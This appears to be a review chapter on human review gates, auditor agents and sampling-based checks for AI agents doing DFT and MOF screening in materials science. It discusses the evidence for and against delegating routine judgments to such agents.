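*MatHarness* gives an unusually full account of human gates in a DFT study. The company Prentis AI built the system and tested it on a copper–zinc catalyst for making methanol. The question was how the molecules that form during the reaction affect a zinc atom in copper, which can sit at the surface or inside the metal. Each molecule shifts the zinc's preference by

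Shift = [E(zinc at surface) − E(zinc inside)] with the molecule − [E(zinc at surface) − E(zinc inside)] without it

A positive shift means that the molecule makes the surface less favourable for zinc.

Over several weeks, the system made 13,679 tool calls, used about 970 GPU-hours on 191 DFT runs and revised its plan six times. People intervened 16 times, or about once every 855 tool calls.

| Type of intervention | Number | What people did |
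|---|---|---|
| Initial specification | 1 | Set the research objective |
| Local correction | 3 | Assigned DFT jobs to suitable hardware, limited which processes the agent could stop, and fixed a fault that made a job restart endlessly |
| Method constraint | 1 | Told the system to reject shifts larger than 0.5 eV, as a sign that the surface had rearranged |
| Goal steering | 2 | Widened the question to include the shape of the surface, and split the results into two papers, which the system later merged |
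| Approval at a decision point | 9 | Approved the choices described below |

Of the nine approvals, one selected the research proposal and plan, and another required a uniform k-point density. In two others, people approved DFT tests of a machine-learning potential's accuracy, then agreed to limit the potential's role. Three allocated computing time to the first set of DFT jobs, zinc-rich alloys and an extra test of one claim. In the last two, people accepted incomplete relaxations and signed off on the final claims.

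An auditor agent also reviewed the work at milestones and could block a result. It blocked a ranking of four copper surfaces because the agent doing the calculations had used a different k-point mesh for each surface, which could have caused the differences between them. New calculations with a uniform k-point density gave the same order, but the original calculations weren't enough to establish it.

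The potential was a more serious problem. In 171 quick calculations, it predicted that most molecules would leave the zinc's preference roughly unchanged. But in the 17 combinations of molecule, surface and coverage for which the team considered the DFT results reliable, the molecule made the surface less favourable for zinc in 14, made it more favourable in two, and had little effect in one. From then on, the system used the potential only to decide which DFT jobs to run first. A reviewer who had seen only the 171 predictions would have had little reason to object to them, so a pilot batch should include some results from the more accurate method.

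The auditor also challenged the main claim of the draft paper, which was that the shape of the surface reverses the effect of a molecule called formate. The shift was −0.43 eV on the flat Cu(100) surface and +0.14 eV on the stepped Cu(211) surface. However, formate covered the two surfaces to different extents, so the coverage could have caused the difference. With a person's approval, the system moved computing time from a less important calculation to a test at several coverages, where 1 would be a full layer:

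| Coverage | Shift on Cu(100) | Shift on Cu(211) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | not tested | −0.12 eV |
| 0.06 | −0.65 eV | not tested |
| 0.08 | not tested | +0.14 eV |
| 0.13 | −0.11 eV | not tested |
| 0.19 | −0.43 eV | not tested |

Formate draws zinc to both surfaces at low coverage, so the system withdrew the claim. The paper now concludes that surface shape determines the coverage at which the effect reverses.

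The correction improved the paper, but the original claim was partly right. At a coverage of 0.08, the two surfaces probably still have opposite signs, since Cu(100) has negative shifts at both 0.06 and 0.13. The value of −0.65 eV is also beyond the 0.5 eV limit used to exclude eight other results. A person signing off on the claim should have asked about both points. The limit is risky because it can discard large, real effects along with faulty calculations.

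The paper is not always clear about who did what. It presents the endlessly restarting job as a failure that the system diagnosed and repaired, but also counts the repair as a human correction. All nine decisions in its list are approvals, so the list contains no evidence that people would have stopped a bad proposal.

One of those approvals was to accept 29 of the 50 main relaxations even though their forces were still above the limit. Their energies had stopped changing, but a flat energy can hide a large error in a soft structure. The developers therefore describe the trends as qualitative to semi-quantitative.

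The study also reports only a single run, which the developers evaluated themselves, with domain experts verifying the main claims. The only baseline was a language model without tools that gave one answer per case. Of eight test cases, MatHarness accepted all four valid ones and caught all four flawed ones, while the baseline accepted no valid ones and caught two flawed ones. A comparison with another tool-using agent, or with MatHarness without its human gates, would be more informative.

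The developers turned the four technical interventions into reusable instructions and expect future studies to need only the other kinds of intervention. That is plausible for hardware problems, but a new material would probably bring new technical problems too.

### How DREAMS-MOF divided the decisions

Chen and colleagues left more of the initial choices to the researcher. Their agent proposed the order of the steps, the simulation conditions and the rules for selecting candidates, and a researcher reviewed them. The researcher set the criteria for the first filter, which removed 89% of the 64,071 frameworks. This division is sensible because nobody sees most of the materials that an early filter removes.

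Before each task, the agent presents a plan with the tool settings and the pass and error rates it expects. The researcher can edit the plan but must give a reason for changing a threshold, and nobody can change a threshold once the task starts. Before a computationally intensive stage, the tools run on a few files to reveal failures. If a property calculator's error rate then exceeds a fixed limit, code stops the calculator even if the agent decides to continue.

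Chen and colleagues describe a later update, which added 3,919 structures, as a run from one plain-language instruction. The run saved a lot of effort, but a researcher still confirmed the plan for every task.

Another test measured whether DREAMS-MOF could notice faults that raise no error message. It used 24 batches of 200 files with results from programs that check MOF structures. Nine batches contained some altered results, which made bad structures pass in some batches and good structures fail in others. The other 15 batches were unaltered. DREAMS-MOF had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on altered and unaltered batches) of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for an agent with the same tools but no review after each step.

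The result supports frequent checks during a run, but every altered batch in the test had at least one count outside its normal range, and the agent knew those ranges. A fault that affects only one or two files may leave every count normal, so someone also has to look at individual results.

### How many results to check

Nobody can inspect every result in a large screen, but a random sample can show whether a fault is common. If a share f of the results is defective, each random check misses the defects with probability 1 − f. The chance that n checks find at least one is

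Chance of finding a defect = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the results are defective, 59 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| Share of results that are defective | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Chance with only 20 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 88% |
| 7% | 42 | 77% |
| 5% | 59 | 64% |
| 2% | 149 | 33% |
| 1% | 299 | 18% |

For a large screen, the number of checks needed depends on the defect rate and hardly at all on the number of materials, so the same 59 checks work for 5,000 materials or 500,000.

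The 7% row matches the failure rate in a real test. *Agentic programs as an emerging form of scientific software* (Lim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes DeMARS, a system that builds ordered models of disordered crystals. DeMARS processed 100 randomly chosen crystals without human help, and manual inspection afterwards found seven of the models inadequate. At that rate, a reviewer who checked ten random models would have only about an even chance of finding an inadequate one. Six of the seven had calculated X-ray patterns that broadly agreed with those of the original structures, so a rough comparison of patterns would probably have missed them.

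The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every defect. If the reviewer recognises only a share d of them, f is replaced by f × d. At a defect rate of 5% and a recognition rate of 60%, the reviewer needs 99 checks instead of 59. A group can estimate d by secretly adding results with known defects to the sample and counting how many the reviewer finds.

When a reviewer finds a defect, they should look for its cause and search all the results for the same fault, because correcting only the sampled material would leave the others wrong. After the repair, the reviewer needs a new random sample, because the repair may have introduced other errors. Sampling each chemical family separately also helps. If magnetic oxides make up 2% of a screen, 59 random checks of the whole screen would include only about one of them, so the reviewer could miss the fault even if all of them had the wrong magnetic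 state.

### Why the shortlist needs full review

A random sample of the whole screen provides very little information about the shortlist. If 20 of 10,000 materials reach the shortlist, 59 random checks have only about an 11% chance of including any of them. Errors can also be more common on the shortlist, as explained earlier.

A rare fault can decide the result of a screen. In the KAIST experiment, only six of the 12,499 database entries could distort the screen, yet nearly all the agents chose one of them. Random checks of 59 database entries would have about a 3% chance of including any of the six, whereas a full review of the shortlist would have included the winning entry.

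Checks of real shortlists have also found problems. Chen and colleagues simulated how the pores of their finalists open and close. In one finalist, SOYZOY, the openings stayed below 3.05 Å, so carbon dioxide may not be able to get in. The earlier simulations had missed this because they placed the gas directly inside the pores. Sn3Sc, one of Catalyst-Agent's five carbon dioxide catalysts, narrowly failed its DFT check, but Chandrasekhar and colleagues checked only one of the other four. DFT checks of the remaining three would have been fairly quick, so there was little reason to rely on a sample.

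Reviewing only the shortlist isn't enough either, because it leaves out any good materials the screen wrongly rejected. A group should also check a random sample of the rejected materials, weighted towards the cutoff as described earlier. If a check takes 20 minutes, 59 random checks take about 20 hours, which is little time compared with a screen that took weeks.

### Reviewer overload and uncritical approval

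Agents can easily produce more than people can check. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes research runs that produced results faster than the team could review them. It also cites ScientistTwo, a project that generated 86 papers, of which human reviewers read only 33.

Adding a human reviewer may achieve little if that person can't review properly. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a reviewer may see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check the work or lack the authority to stop it. In a materials screen, a reviewer might receive an energy above the hull without the competing phases, or see the protocol only after the jobs have finished. The book's main advice is to make checking easier than approving without a check. For a MOF, the agent could show the file's formula next to the one in the original paper, along with the sum of the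 charges.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research on two mistakes people make when they rely on automation. They follow wrong advice, and they overlook problems that the system did not flag. The second mistake is especially dangerous in a materials screen, because people may assume from an agent's list of anomalies that everything else is fine. Random checks should therefore include results with no warnings.

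An agent's explanation can weaken human review. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase over-reliance, although they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that reviewers may adopt the agent's view of the problem instead of testing it. Their approval would then show only that they agree with the agent. If an agent reports that a MOF has unusually large pores, a picture of the structure and a link to the original paper are more useful to a reviewer than a page of fluent reasoning explaining why it does.

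One remedy for over-reliance on AI is to have people decide before they see its recommendation. A reviewer could look at the structure of a magnetic oxide and write down the expected magnetic order, cell volume and range of band gaps, then open the agent's results. Research cited in *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) found that this reduces over-reliance, but that users like it less than easier interfaces. A group could therefore reserve it for the shortlist and the main claims.

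Most of this evidence comes from other fields, such as medicine and data labelling, so the effects may be larger or smaller for experts reviewing DFT calculations. *Usable Is Not Enough* notes that developers of systems with human checkpoints rarely test whether users trust unchecked output. Planting faults in the output would be a simple way to test this in a materials group.

### How much judgment to delegate

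Many developers want people to set the goals and agents to do the rest. Chandrasekhar and colleagues argue that human decisions are now the main obstacle to large catalyst screens, and they want researchers to focus on objectives, high-level coordination and pattern recognition. Wang and colleagues say that DREAMS-DFT comes close to exploring a defined set of materials on its own, with much less need for human expertise.

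Lim and colleagues make the strongest case for delegation, but only for narrow tasks. In their view, people should define the task, its scope and its governing principles, and a mature program should then run without anyone checking each case. It should return either a validated result or a clear statement that it could not produce one. They argue that human reasoning is slow and costly, and that researchers already trust ordinary software in this way.

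Some of that trust in DeMARS came from long supervision. The team refined it on more than 800 disordered crystals, and people often had to inspect its early results. Whenever they found a new kind of failure, the system turned the lesson into a written rule or code, with human approval for major changes. The checks also needed correction. One reported 160 defects in a chemically correct structure because it had confused two kinds of carbon and nitrogen atoms.

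Luthra and colleagues, who ran the X-ray experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory, think scientists must remain responsible for judging the evidence themselves, even when agents explain methods and suggest next steps. They describe this as a requirement for reliable work with agents, not as a rule of the laboratory.

Their records partly support this view. The scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure, and that the software had assigned orientations where the data had no valid peak. The agents had missed both problems, which were visible in the plots. But agents also caught the scientist's mistakes, such as giving the wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten. In each of the three sessions, at least 59% of corrections involved more than one participant. This is good evidence for combining people and agents, though it comes from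 one scientist working with one system.

Materials science lacks an easy way to confirm an answer. Pires and colleagues contrast it with mathematics, where a proof assistant can check each step. Checking whether a compound is stable takes at least a DFT calculation, and checking how to make it takes laboratory work. Alfred and Sundararaghavan conclude that equations are also hard to confirm, because their agent could return a wrong one that fitted the data well.

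*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* makes a more practical case for keeping people involved. Human reviewers are less likely to share the agents' errors, and they can lose their reputation if they approve bad work. These advantages may not last, since more varied agents or stronger automatic tests could reduce the need for people at some review gates.

The two sides disagree less about practice than their general statements suggest. Chandrasekhar and colleagues still recommend more accurate calculations and experiments for candidates near a cutoff, and Lim and colleagues keep people in charge of the objective and the rules. They disagree mainly about routine judgments during a run, where the need for human review should depend on whether a test can expose a wrong decision.

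Code can test whether a model of a disordered crystal has the right composition and charge, so an agent can reasonably build thousands of these models if people inspect a sample. For now, people should decide whether a 2.4 Å pore limit suits the purpose of a screen and whether a new compound deserves a month of laboratory work, because no similar test exists for either decision.

Whether a 93% success rate is high enough also depends on the use. If DeMARS prepared 1,000 structures at that rate, about 70 would be inadequate. That could be acceptable in a coarse filter with later checks, but not in a database that other groups will use as a reference.

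A direct test of human gates would run the same screen with and without each gate, then count the errors that reached the shortlist and the hours reviewers spent. The MatHarness and X-ray studies don't provide this comparison, because neither included a run without people.
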